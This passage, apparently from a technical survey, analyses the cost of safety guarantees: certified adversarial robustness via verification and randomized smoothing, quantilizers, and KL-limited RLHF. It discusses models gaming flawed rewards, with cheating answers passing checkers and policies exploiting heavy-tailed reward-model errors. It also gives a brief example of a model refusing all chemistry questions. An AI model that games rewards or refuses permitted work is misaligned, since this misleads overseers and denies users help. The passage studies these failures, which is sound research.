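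The loss of accuracy is then a real consequence of the guarantee, not a modelling artefact, but it may still not be worth accepting. Suppose the weak features identify the class almost perfectly and the adversary attacks only some of the inputs. The accurate classifier fails on nearly all the attacked inputs, and the robust one fails on 5% of all inputs, so the robust classifier makes fewer mistakes overall only if the adversary attacks more than about 5% of inputs. Attacks on a photo library are probably much rarer than that. Spam filters are attacked all the time, and spammers can reword their messages to evade a filter that relies on wording. The filter's developers can avoid some of the loss by adding evidence that is harder for spammers to change, such as the sending server's history.

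## How much more does it cost to prove that a classifier is robust?

A classifier may resist every small change to an input even if no one can prove it. Robust accuracy on leaderboards is measured by attacking classifiers, which can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none. A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change up to a stated size, called the radius, alters the classifier's answer for a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for the chosen radius. It cannot exceed the true robust accuracy at that radius.

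Requiring a proof of robustness can lower performance in two ways. The proof method may fail on inputs where the classifier is robust, or the developer may have to build a less accurate classifier so that the proof succeeds. Whether robustness itself lowers accuracy is a separate question.

### Exact proofs take too long

Many image classifiers are networks of units called ReLUs. A ReLU is on when its input is positive, in which case it outputs that input, and otherwise it is off and outputs 0. A fixed network of ReLUs is simple enough to check exactly, even though no procedure can check every possible computer program. Once we know which units are on, the network's output is a linear function of its input, and we can use a linear program to search for a harmful change to the input. An exact verifier works through the combinations of on and off units until it finds a harmful change or rules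 them all out. Given enough time, it certifies every input on which the classifier is robust, so the proof requires only computation.

Proving that a classifier is robust can take an enormous amount of time. If an attack might switch any of 300 units on or off, there are about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations. Verifiers can skip most of them in easy cases, but the problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is always fast. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 unit outputs. Even those networks needed a kind of training that limited what they could represent.

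This hardness applies to worst-case networks, and developers can choose which network to build. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the boundary between two classes. The nearest-example classifier from the previous section is also easy to certify. If a picture is at distance 1 from the nearest possible cat and 3 from the nearest possible dog, no change smaller than 1 can alter the answer. Nobody can build that classifier for real photos, so the difficulty is finding a classifier that is accurate, robust and easy to verify.

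### Faster proofs that sometimes fail

Conservative methods are faster because they don't have to certify every safe input. The simplest, interval bound propagation, computes the range of values each unit could take and passes these ranges from layer to layer.

Suppose two ReLUs compute $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(-x,0)$, and the network adds them to get $|x|$. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so the interval method bounds the sum by 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two outputs are never both positive. If the classifier changes its answer only when the sum exceeds 1.5, the method fails to certify the input, even though the answer is the same for every $x$ in this range.

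Better training cannot always make a network certifiable by interval arithmetic. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for some sets of just three points on a line, interval arithmetic cannot completely certify any ReLU network's classification. If the network has a single hidden layer, the method fails on some simple datasets even when complete certification is not required.

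Convex relaxations retain more information than intervals do. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output is at most $u(z-l)/(u-l)$. In the example, this bounds the two units by $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which add up to 1, so the method finds the true maximum. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that, for functions of one variable, convex relaxations in general don't have the kind of fundamental limit that intervals have.

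The relaxations did much worse on real networks, which have many variables. Salman, Yang and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that a large family of these methods could give (*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, 2019). On networks for handwritten digits and small photos, even these bounds couldn't certify most of the inputs that attacks had failed to break and existing verifiers had failed to certify.

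The barrier applies only to that family of relaxations. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it by describing each unit more tightly, and the fast version of its method certifies more than the best possible method in the original family.

### Certifying a classifier by adding noise

Randomized smoothing works without analysing the network. Cohen and colleagues take any base classifier and make many copies of the input, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the base classifier's most common answer on these copies. The noise is much larger than the attack, so the attack can change the vote only slightly.

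Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No change with an $\ell_2$ size below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a change of that size could alter 1,000 of the image's numbers by about 5 of the usual 255 brightness steps.

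In the two-class proof, the worst case is the base classifier whose vote an attack of size $r$ would change most. This is a linear classifier with its boundary perpendicular to the attack, for which the probability of the original answer falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$. In the example, an attack of size 0.5 lowers this probability from 90% to 61% at worst, and an attack of size 0.64 lowers it to 50%. The formula is tight because knowing only $p_A$ and $p_B$ is not enough to rule out this linear classifier.

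In practice nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, so the certificate relies on a lower bound estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. Even if all $n$ copies get the same answer, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is only $0.001^{1/n}$. With 100,000 copies, this limits the certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$, even for a classifier that gives every image the same answer and so has an infinite true radius. Raising the limit to $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to process 100,000 copies of each image from the ImageNet photo collection. At that rate, 24 million copies would have taken more than seven hours per image.

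A developer can also get a larger radius by adding more noise, which hides details that the classifier needs.

### Certified accuracy today

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this tradeoff in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* with 10,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a modern image generator to remove much of the noise before classification.

| Images | Noise $\sigma$ | Standard accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 2 |
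|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | chosen for each image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet | chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 17.0% |

The zeros result from the sampling cap. With 10,000 copies per image, the largest certifiable radius is $3.2\sigma$, or 1.6 at $\sigma=0.5$, so no classifier could have scored above zero at radius 2. With about 218,000 copies, some images might have been certified at that radius.

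The losses of accuracy are still large. The classifier in the first row of the table has about 13 points less standard accuracy than an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which reaches 99.4%, and it certifies only 57% of images at a radius of 0.5. These figures aren't the best possible for each radius, because the classifiers in the fixed-noise rows use ready-made parts, and classifiers tuned for a single noise level do better.

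The rows with noise "chosen for each image" show the method Sun and colleagues propose. One smoothed model picks a noise level for the image, and a second classifies the image at that level. Each step has its own certified radius, and the smaller one applies to the final answer. On CIFAR-10, certification takes 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1. The method gives useful certificates at both small and large radii, which no single noise level does. The tradeoff remains, since on ImageNet a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 still certifies more images at every reported radius up to 1.5.

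Methods that analyse the network directly can need much less computation but tend to give lower certified accuracy. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) lists a certified accuracy of 35.0% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14 for one such method, which runs the network once per image. Smoothing reaches 56.1% with 2,000 runs per image, though on a different type of network.

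### Why smoothing struggles with large images

Smoothing works best against $\ell_2$ attacks. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who may change each of an image's $d$ pixel values by $\varepsilon$ can move the image a straight-line distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For the usual $\varepsilon=8/255$, that distance is 1.7 on CIFAR-10 but 12.2 on a 224×224 colour image. With $p_A=0.9$ and two classes, a Gaussian certificate for the larger image would need noise with $\sigma\approx9.5$, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

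Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other attacks. Three papers from 2020 showed how little this can help: *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* by Blum, Dick and colleagues, *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* by Kumar, Levine and colleagues, and *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* by Yang, Duan and colleagues. They cover $\ell_p$ attacks, where the change $\delta$ to the input has limited size $(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The $\ell_\infty$ attack is the limit as $p$ grows.

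| Theorem | Attacks | Noise | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | $p>2$ | Any distribution, the same for all inputs | Noise variance in 99% of pixels must grow like $d^{1-2/p}$ to protect every base classifier |
| Kumar and colleagues | $p>2$ | Independent and identical for each number | Radius shrinks like $d^{-(1/2-1/p)}$ for the worst classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ |
| Yang and colleagues | $p\ge1$ | Any distribution, even one that varies with the input | Radius is at most of order $\min(1,d^{1/p-1/2})$ if the certificate uses only the probability of the answer |

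The proof by Kumar and colleagues uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all $d$ numbers. Independent noise changes this sum by about $\sigma\sqrt d$, while an attacker who adds $\varepsilon$ to every number changes it by $\varepsilon d$. The attacker therefore succeeds once $\varepsilon$ is more than a few times $\sigma/\sqrt d$. With $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the theorem caps the $\ell_\infty$ radius at $2.24\sigma/\sqrt d$, compared with $1.28\sigma/\sqrt d$ for Gaussian noise. To cover changes of 8/255 on the larger image, any noise of this kind needs $\sigma$ of at least 5.4. Accuracy would presumably be very low at that level, since $\sigma=1$ already lowers ImageNet accuracy to 56%.

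Blum and colleagues allow any noise distribution, and their proof again compares two similar worlds. Noisy copies of the original image and of the attacked one must be hard to tell apart, because otherwise some base classifier would distinguish them and change its answer. But their constants are loose, and for the same image and probabilities the theorem requires an average noise level of only 0.24, which today's classifiers tolerate. The theorem therefore shows how the noise must grow with $d$, but it doesn't rule out useful certificates for images of this size.

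The theorem of Yang and colleagues assumes that any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more must remain distinguishable after smoothing. For $\ell_\infty$, these include two pictures that differ in a single pixel, which a photo classifier rarely needs to tell apart. Cohen and colleagues had noted that classifiers can tolerate more noise in larger images. If we enlarge a picture from 56×56 to 224×224, a classifier can average blocks of 16 pixels, which cuts the noise to a quarter. It can then tolerate four times the $\sigma$, and since $\sqrt d$ also grows by a factor of four, the $\ell_\infty$ radius stays the same. The radius therefore shrinks when the classifier depends on fine detail that averaging would destroy, not simply because the image is larger.

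### A limit on proofs, not on classifiers

These theorems apply to certificates that must hold for the worst base classifier with the observed probabilities. A real network may be far more robust than a classifier that adds up pixels, and a certificate that uses more information about the network can take advantage of this.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example, in which the base classifier returns the same answer almost everywhere, so no attack can change the vote. If the noise is spread evenly over a ball and an attack moves an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 numbers) by a tenth of the ball's radius, the standard certificate guarantees the correct answer only about 0.6% of the vote. This is because the certificate uses information only from inside the ball and must allow for the worst case everywhere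 outside it. In the paper's tests on real networks, the standard certificate was too pessimistic for nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images.

They proved that testing the base classifier with additional kinds of noise can bring the certificate as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. This doesn't change the smoothed classifier, so its accuracy stays the same. In general, however, the number of noise distributions their proof needs grows exponentially with $d$, so the obstacle is now computation rather than accuracy, as with exact verification.

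Assumptions about the network can reduce that computation. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses just one extra noise distribution and assumes that the base classifier makes essentially no mistakes on a fixed share of the noisy copies, those with the least noise. For large enough $d$, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is then at least $0.02\sigma\sqrt d$, so the $\ell_\infty$ radius no longer shrinks as $d$ grows. If 224×224 images are large enough for the theorem to apply, $\sigma=0.5$ gives an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Li and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may satisfy the assumption for a significant share of images.

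According to *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), also using the gradient of the vote, meaning how fast it changes as the input moves, gives a larger $\ell_2$ radius for every classifier that isn't linear. But Li and colleagues report that the gain is fairly small in practice and takes many samples. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces the dimension by smoothing two smaller versions of the image.

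### Cheaper certificates with weaker guarantees

The number of network runs is still a practical obstacle. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of these runs with a formula in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The formula treats the network as linear near the input, so the certificate seems only as reliable as that approximation.

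Zargarbashi and colleagues openly weaken the guarantee. Their method, ProxC, approves an answer if an easily computed score, such as the network's confidence, exceeds a threshold. ProxC uses a sample of ordinary images to set the threshold so that, on average, it approves an answer changed by an attack for at most 5% of future images. This marginal guarantee limits the average failure rate but proves nothing about any single image.

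On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14 and with $\sigma=0.5$, ProxC certifies 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. Certification takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, not counting the 50 runs used to choose the answer. If ProxC falls back on the full certificate whenever the score is too low, it certifies 72% of images, and certification takes 779 runs on average.

The savings depend on a small radius. In the simplest version, ProxC tests the threshold on noisy copies of the sample images and uses the smoothing formula to allow for attacks. At a radius of 0.14, an attack can raise a failure rate of 2.7% to at most 5%, so the threshold must keep failures on those copies below 2.7%. At a radius of 1, the limit would be 0.013%, and meeting it would take at least 7,500 sample images without a single failure.

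An average guarantee can also protect some images less than others. If one class makes up 5% of all images, the guarantee allows an attacker to succeed on every image in that class. It assumes that the original images resemble the sample, so an attacker who submits only images from that class could succeed much more than 5% of the time.

### What a certificate leaves unproved

Even a full certificate for each image does not show that the classifier's answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate measures only the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. An attacker who moves a picture of a cat far enough into the region that the classifier labels "dog" can therefore obtain a valid certificate for "dog", and a classifier that gives every input the same answer can certify all of them. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers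 who can see the certificates can use them to rule out places to search for adversarial inputs.

A certificate is more useful if something else limits how much an attacker can change the image. Suppose the attacker can change it by at most 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certificate with a radius of 0.64. The original image is then within the certified region, so the classifier would have given it the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the classifier may have misclassified the original. If the attacker can rotate the image slightly, the straight-line distance from the original is usually far larger than 0.64, so the certificate does not apply.

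## How much reward must a system forgo to stay close to trusted behaviour?

A certificate covers one harm the developer has named in advance, such as a wrong label after a small change to the input. Developers of a system that writes text or makes plans usually cannot list everything that might go wrong. But they may trust some existing behaviour, such as what a careful person would do, because it rarely causes harm of any kind. If the system's choices stay close enough to that behaviour, harm should remain rare, including kinds nobody thought of. The system may then have to forgo unusual actions that would have earned more reward.

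### Sampling from the best trusted actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a precise rule called the quantilizer in a paper presented in 2016. A base distribution $\gamma$ gives each action the probability that the trusted behaviour would take it. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions by a reward function and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution. With $q=1$ it imitates the trusted behaviour, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

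A quantilizer takes the actions in the top fraction $1/q$ times as often as the base does, and takes the others never. No action's probability $P(a)$ therefore exceeds $\gamma(a)/q$, so for any cost function $c$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The developer doesn't need to know $c$. Whatever the harm is, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted behaviour.

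No other policy with this guarantee earns more than the quantilizer. Suppose a policy satisfies the inequality for every cost function. One of those functions assigns a cost of 1 to a single action $a$ and 0 to everything else, so $P(a)\le\gamma(a)/q$, and the same holds for every other action. The policy that earns the most under these caps takes the best action as often as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. That policy is the quantilizer, so the bound is tight.

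Suppose rewards under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With $q=0.01$, the quantilizer draws from actions worth between 0.99 and 1 and earns 0.995 on average. If the trusted behaviour causes a harm once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. An unrestricted agent would earn 1, so this guarantee lowers the average reward by only 0.005.

A system must forgo much more reward when rare actions are worth far more than common ones. The table compares evenly spread rewards with two distributions with no maximum reward. In the exponential distribution, the chance of a reward above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, and in the power law it is $1/x^2$ for $x\ge1$.

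| Largest increase in harm, $1/q$ | Even rewards | Exponential rewards | Power-law rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 5.6 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 10.2 | 200 |

A developer has almost no reason to go beyond a factor of 100 when rewards are evenly distributed, but if rewards follow a power law, stopping there forgoes 90% of the reward that a factor of 10,000 would allow.

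Suppose we add one action worth 1,000 to the even rewards, and the base takes it once in a million decisions. The quantilizer with $q=0.01$ takes it once in 10,000 decisions and earns about 1.1 on average, while a maximiser earns 1,000. The guarantee treats all rare actions alike, because any of them could be the harmful one. For the quantilizer to take the valuable action half the time, the guarantee would therefore have to allow any equally rare disaster to happen half the time too.

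### Repeated decisions and hidden benefits

MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The factor $1/q$ applies to one decision, and it can multiply over several. Suppose the trusted behaviour makes 20 choices by tossing a fair coin, and harm follows only from one particular sequence, which has a chance of about one in a million. If the option in that sequence earns 1 at each step and the other earns nothing, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ at each step always follows the sequence, so the harm becomes certain. Applying $q=0.5$ to the whole sequence at once limits the increase to a factor of 2, but the average reward drops from 20 to 11.8. If the total harm were the sum of separate harms at each step, quantilizing each choice would keep the factor at 2.

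The theorem also assumes that hidden effects can only be bad. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) writes the true reward as the stated reward plus a hidden part, and assumes that this part averages at least $-k$ under the trusted behaviour. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its average stated reward minus $k/q$. With stated rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, this guarantee is $1-\frac q2-\frac kq$, which is largest at $q=\sqrt{2k}$. For an average hidden loss of 0.00005 under the trusted behaviour, the best $q$ is 0.01 and the guaranteed reward is 0.99. For a loss of 0.02, the best $q$ is 0.2 and the guarantee drops to 0.8.

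Carey proved that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the trusted behaviour has any guarantee. Suppose the trusted behaviour chooses equally between one action with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another with a hidden loss of 1,000, so the hidden effects cancel on average. A quantilizer that keeps only the second action, because its stated reward is slightly higher, loses 1,000 every time. If hidden losses have a known maximum, either maximising or imitating gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

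Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with a misleading stated reward. In all three, they achieved more true reward than a system trained to maximise the stated reward. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, which involved a hopping robot. Imitation did somewhat better than quantilizers in a pinball game, the only task that met the theorem's condition.

### The limit used to train language models

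Developers of language models usually limit a different distance. They first train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, so that it gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. They then adjust the base model $\pi_0$ to raise the average score, with a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

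which is 0 if the two models behave identically. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ makes each response it can give 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence is $\ln100$, or about 4.6.

A KL limit is a weaker guarantee than the quantilizer's because it restricts only the average logarithm of the probability ratio, so a few responses can still become far more likely. Under a KL limit of 4.6, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to 38%, compared with one in 10,000 under the quantilizer. Very small KL limits do limit the increase in any harm's probability. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies Pinsker's inequality, which shows that the probability of any fixed set of responses changes by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. That is 10 percentage points at a KL divergence of 0.02, but above 2 the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

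The usual training objective is to maximise $\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy is a tilted version of the base model,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve for the score, which gives $r=\lambda\ln(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\lambda\ln Z$, and put it into the objective. The result is $\lambda\ln Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. It follows that no policy with the same or a smaller KL divergence from the base can have a higher average score, since it would then beat $\pi^*$ on the objective.

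Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, used the same expression for $r$ to calculate exactly how much the average score can rise. Its average under $\pi^*$ is $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)+\lambda\ln Z$, and its average under $\pi_0$ is $-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)+\lambda\ln Z$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r]=\lambda\bigl(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)\bigr).$$

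This holds for any distribution of scores, provided the averages are finite. Earlier work had only an upper bound, which also assumed that very high scores are rare.

If the base model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, tilting raises their mean by $\sigma^2/\lambda$ and leaves their spread unchanged. Both KL divergences then equal $\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$, so

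$$\text{gain}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}=\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

A limit of 2 allows a gain of two standard deviations, and a limit of 8 allows four. Making the limit four times as strict therefore halves the gain it allows.

At a KL divergence of 4.6, the tilted policy gains 3.03 standard deviations of reward and the quantilizer gains 2.67. The quantilizer forgoes the extra 0.37 in exchange for a stronger guarantee, which limits the damage if the highest scores are mistakes. The base model gives a response that scores more than five standard deviations above average about once in 3.5 million attempts. The quantilizer does so at most once in 35,000 attempts, and the tilted policy about once in 40.

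### How close current methods come

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed how to estimate the whole frontier between score and KL divergence from the base model's responses, before any training. They estimated it for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and compared four methods with it. Best-of-$N$ generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods, and DPO trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

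Best-of-$N$ came close to the limit at every KL divergence tested. The other three methods fell well short, even after an extensive search for good settings. Much of the score that developers forgo with those three is therefore due to the methods themselves rather than the KL limit.

If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 responses averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Its KL divergence from the base model is about 3.6, and the highest average possible at that divergence is 2.69 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-$N$ also has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer, because it keeps one of $N$ draws from the base model and so can't make any response more than $N$ times as likely. With $N=100$, this is the same guarantee as for a quantilizer with $q=0.01$, whose average is slightly higher at 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, as Taylor's theorem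 implies.

The drawback of best-of-$N$ is the amount of computation it requires. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had to generate almost 10,000 responses to each prompt, and score them all with the reward model, to approach the limit at the largest KL divergences. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a similar objection to quantilizing a language model. It argues that the improvement is small for the amount of sampling required, and that a bigger model trained for longer would probably be more capable.

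### What the frontier leaves out

The frontier shows how much score a model can gain while staying close to its base, but not how much capability it loses by moving away. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call KL divergence a "proxy" for the general capabilities the model keeps, but it can overstate or understate the loss. If a model learns to open every answer with a greeting that the base used 1% of the time, the KL divergence rises by 4.6, although the model loses no ability. Suppose instead that one prompt in 1,000 is about chemistry, and the model learns to answer all of these with a refusal that the base gave once in a million times. The KL divergence averaged over all prompts is only 0.014, yet the model no longer answers any chemistry questions. Benchmark tests before and after training measure such losses more directly.

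The limit on reward also depends on the base model. If the base never produces a particular good answer, no finite KL limit allows the trained model to produce it. If better pretraining raises every score by one standard deviation, the whole frontier rises by the same amount, and a model held equally close to the base falls less short of the reward the developer wants. But staying close to a bad base does not prevent harm. If the base causes harm 1% of the time, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ may cause it every time.

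*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) considers a checker that only passes or fails each answer and sometimes passes one that cheats. It proves that, even with optimal training, cheats make up the same share of passed answers to each prompt in the tilted policy as in the base, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Suppose the base passes 20% of the time and one in 50 of its passed answers is a cheat. If training raises the pass rate to nearly 100%, cheating rises from 0.4% of all answers to 2%. The KL penalty keeps the policy from cheating more than that, but strengthening the penalty reduces cheating only by reducing correct answers in the same proportion.

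### When the score itself is wrong

The main reason to stay close to the base is that the reward model makes mistakes, but a KL limit does not always stop a policy from exploiting them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as the true value of a response plus an error. If the errors make the scores heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base.

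Suppose the base's score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A policy that puts 1% of its probability on responses scoring above 1,000 raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the base. Putting only 0.001% on responses scoring above a million gives about the same increase, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. If those high scores are errors, the policy is no better than the base, because it otherwise behaves almost exactly like the base. In general, raising the average by $c$ requires a probability of about $c/t$ on scores above $t$, and the KL divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of one over the base's probability of such scores. With an exponential tail, that logarithm is $t$, so the KL divergence stays near $c$. With a heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks to 0 as $t$ grows, because the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

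If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, however, optimising the score improves the responses. For example, let true value and error both be normal with a standard deviation of 1. At a KL divergence of 2, the score rises by 2.83 and true value by half as much, 1.41. With a perfect reward model, true value would rise by 2. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure can harm the real goal.

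Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. So this failure does not seem to affect those models, although a stronger search might find worse cases. They also point out that training may never find the policies in their theorem, and that in practice, errors probably depend on true value. That dependence could explain why responses eventually got worse as the KL divergence grew in other researchers' earlier experiments.

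Limiting the $\chi^2$ divergence instead of the KL divergence can control heavy-tailed errors. The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $(\pi/\pi_0-1)^2$ over the base's responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves that a policy's average error is at most $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times the root-mean-square error under the base. In the example with the $1/t^3$ tail, the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 100,000 for the policy with the 0.15 KL divergence and 100 million for the other, so a modest $\chi^2$ limit would rule out both.

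*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved similar guarantees for a family of distances called Rényi divergences. The family runs from KL divergence to the logarithm of the largest ratio $\pi/\pi_0$, which a quantilizer limits. In the paper's experiments, the stricter divergences kept the score closer to true quality than KL divergence did.

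### Is closeness necessary?

Under Taylor's theorem, a policy has to stay close to the base only if the guarantee must cover every possible cost function. A policy that takes an action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base fails when all the harm lies in that one action. If the developer learns that the action is harmless, this case is ruled out. In the example with the brilliant action worth 1,000, a single reliable review of that action would let the system take it every time and recover a loss of about 999, without weakening the protection against real harm. The loss therefore comes from not knowing the true objective, and human supervision can recover some of it.

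Another approach is to be cautious about uncertain scores instead of unusual responses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the two kinds of caution as separate settings that can differ in strength. In its cautious version, a response whose score is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ counts as $\mu-s^2/(2\beta)$, where a smaller $\beta$ means more caution. With $\beta=1$, a response with $\mu=2$ and $s=2$ counts as 0, while one with $\mu=1.5$ and $s=0.5$ counts as about 1.4. This rule does not penalise an unusual response if its score is certain.

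Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a reward model to give low scores to responses that an optimiser would exploit, while still agreeing with people's recorded preferences. When they used it to choose among sampled summaries, the share that beat human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. They then trained a policy on this reward model with no KL penalty. It moved far from the original data but still performed about as well as, or better than, leading methods that penalise distance.

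That is fairly good evidence that a KL limit is a design choice. It does not show that developers can ignore distance, because Xu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee compares their method only with policies whose responses the data cover. If a response is unlike anything in the data, a developer has to have someone check it, accept an unknown risk, or limit how much more often the system gives it than the base does.

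## Does safety training have to make a language model less capable?

A limit on how much training may change a language model also caps the reward the model can gain. It doesn't tell us whether the changes that make a model safer also make it worse at mathematics or coding. Young said that this possible loss of capability, called the alignment tax, had no mathematical definition, and proposed one based on geometry.

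Each layer of a language model encodes the input text as a long list of numbers, called a representation. Some concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of representations. For example, moving a representation in one direction makes the model more likely to refuse a request. Young assumes that safety is one such direction and that every capability has its own direction.

### Safety and capability as directions

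Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the safety direction and the direction of one capability. Safety training shifts the representation by a distance of at most $B$, which stands in for the KL limit when changes are small. The safety gain $\Delta_S$ is how far the shift goes in the safety direction, and $\Delta_C$ is how far it goes in the capability direction. Young proved that the largest safety gain for a given change in capability is

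$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

The first term is the part of the capability change that also counts as safety. By Pythagoras' theorem, the shift can still cover a distance of $\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$ at right angles to the capability direction, and a fraction $\sin\alpha$ of that distance adds to safety. Each point on this frontier can be reached by some shift, so the bound is tight within the model. The table uses $B=1$.

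| Change in capability | Largest safety gain, $\alpha=60°$ | Largest safety gain, $\alpha=120°$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| +0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

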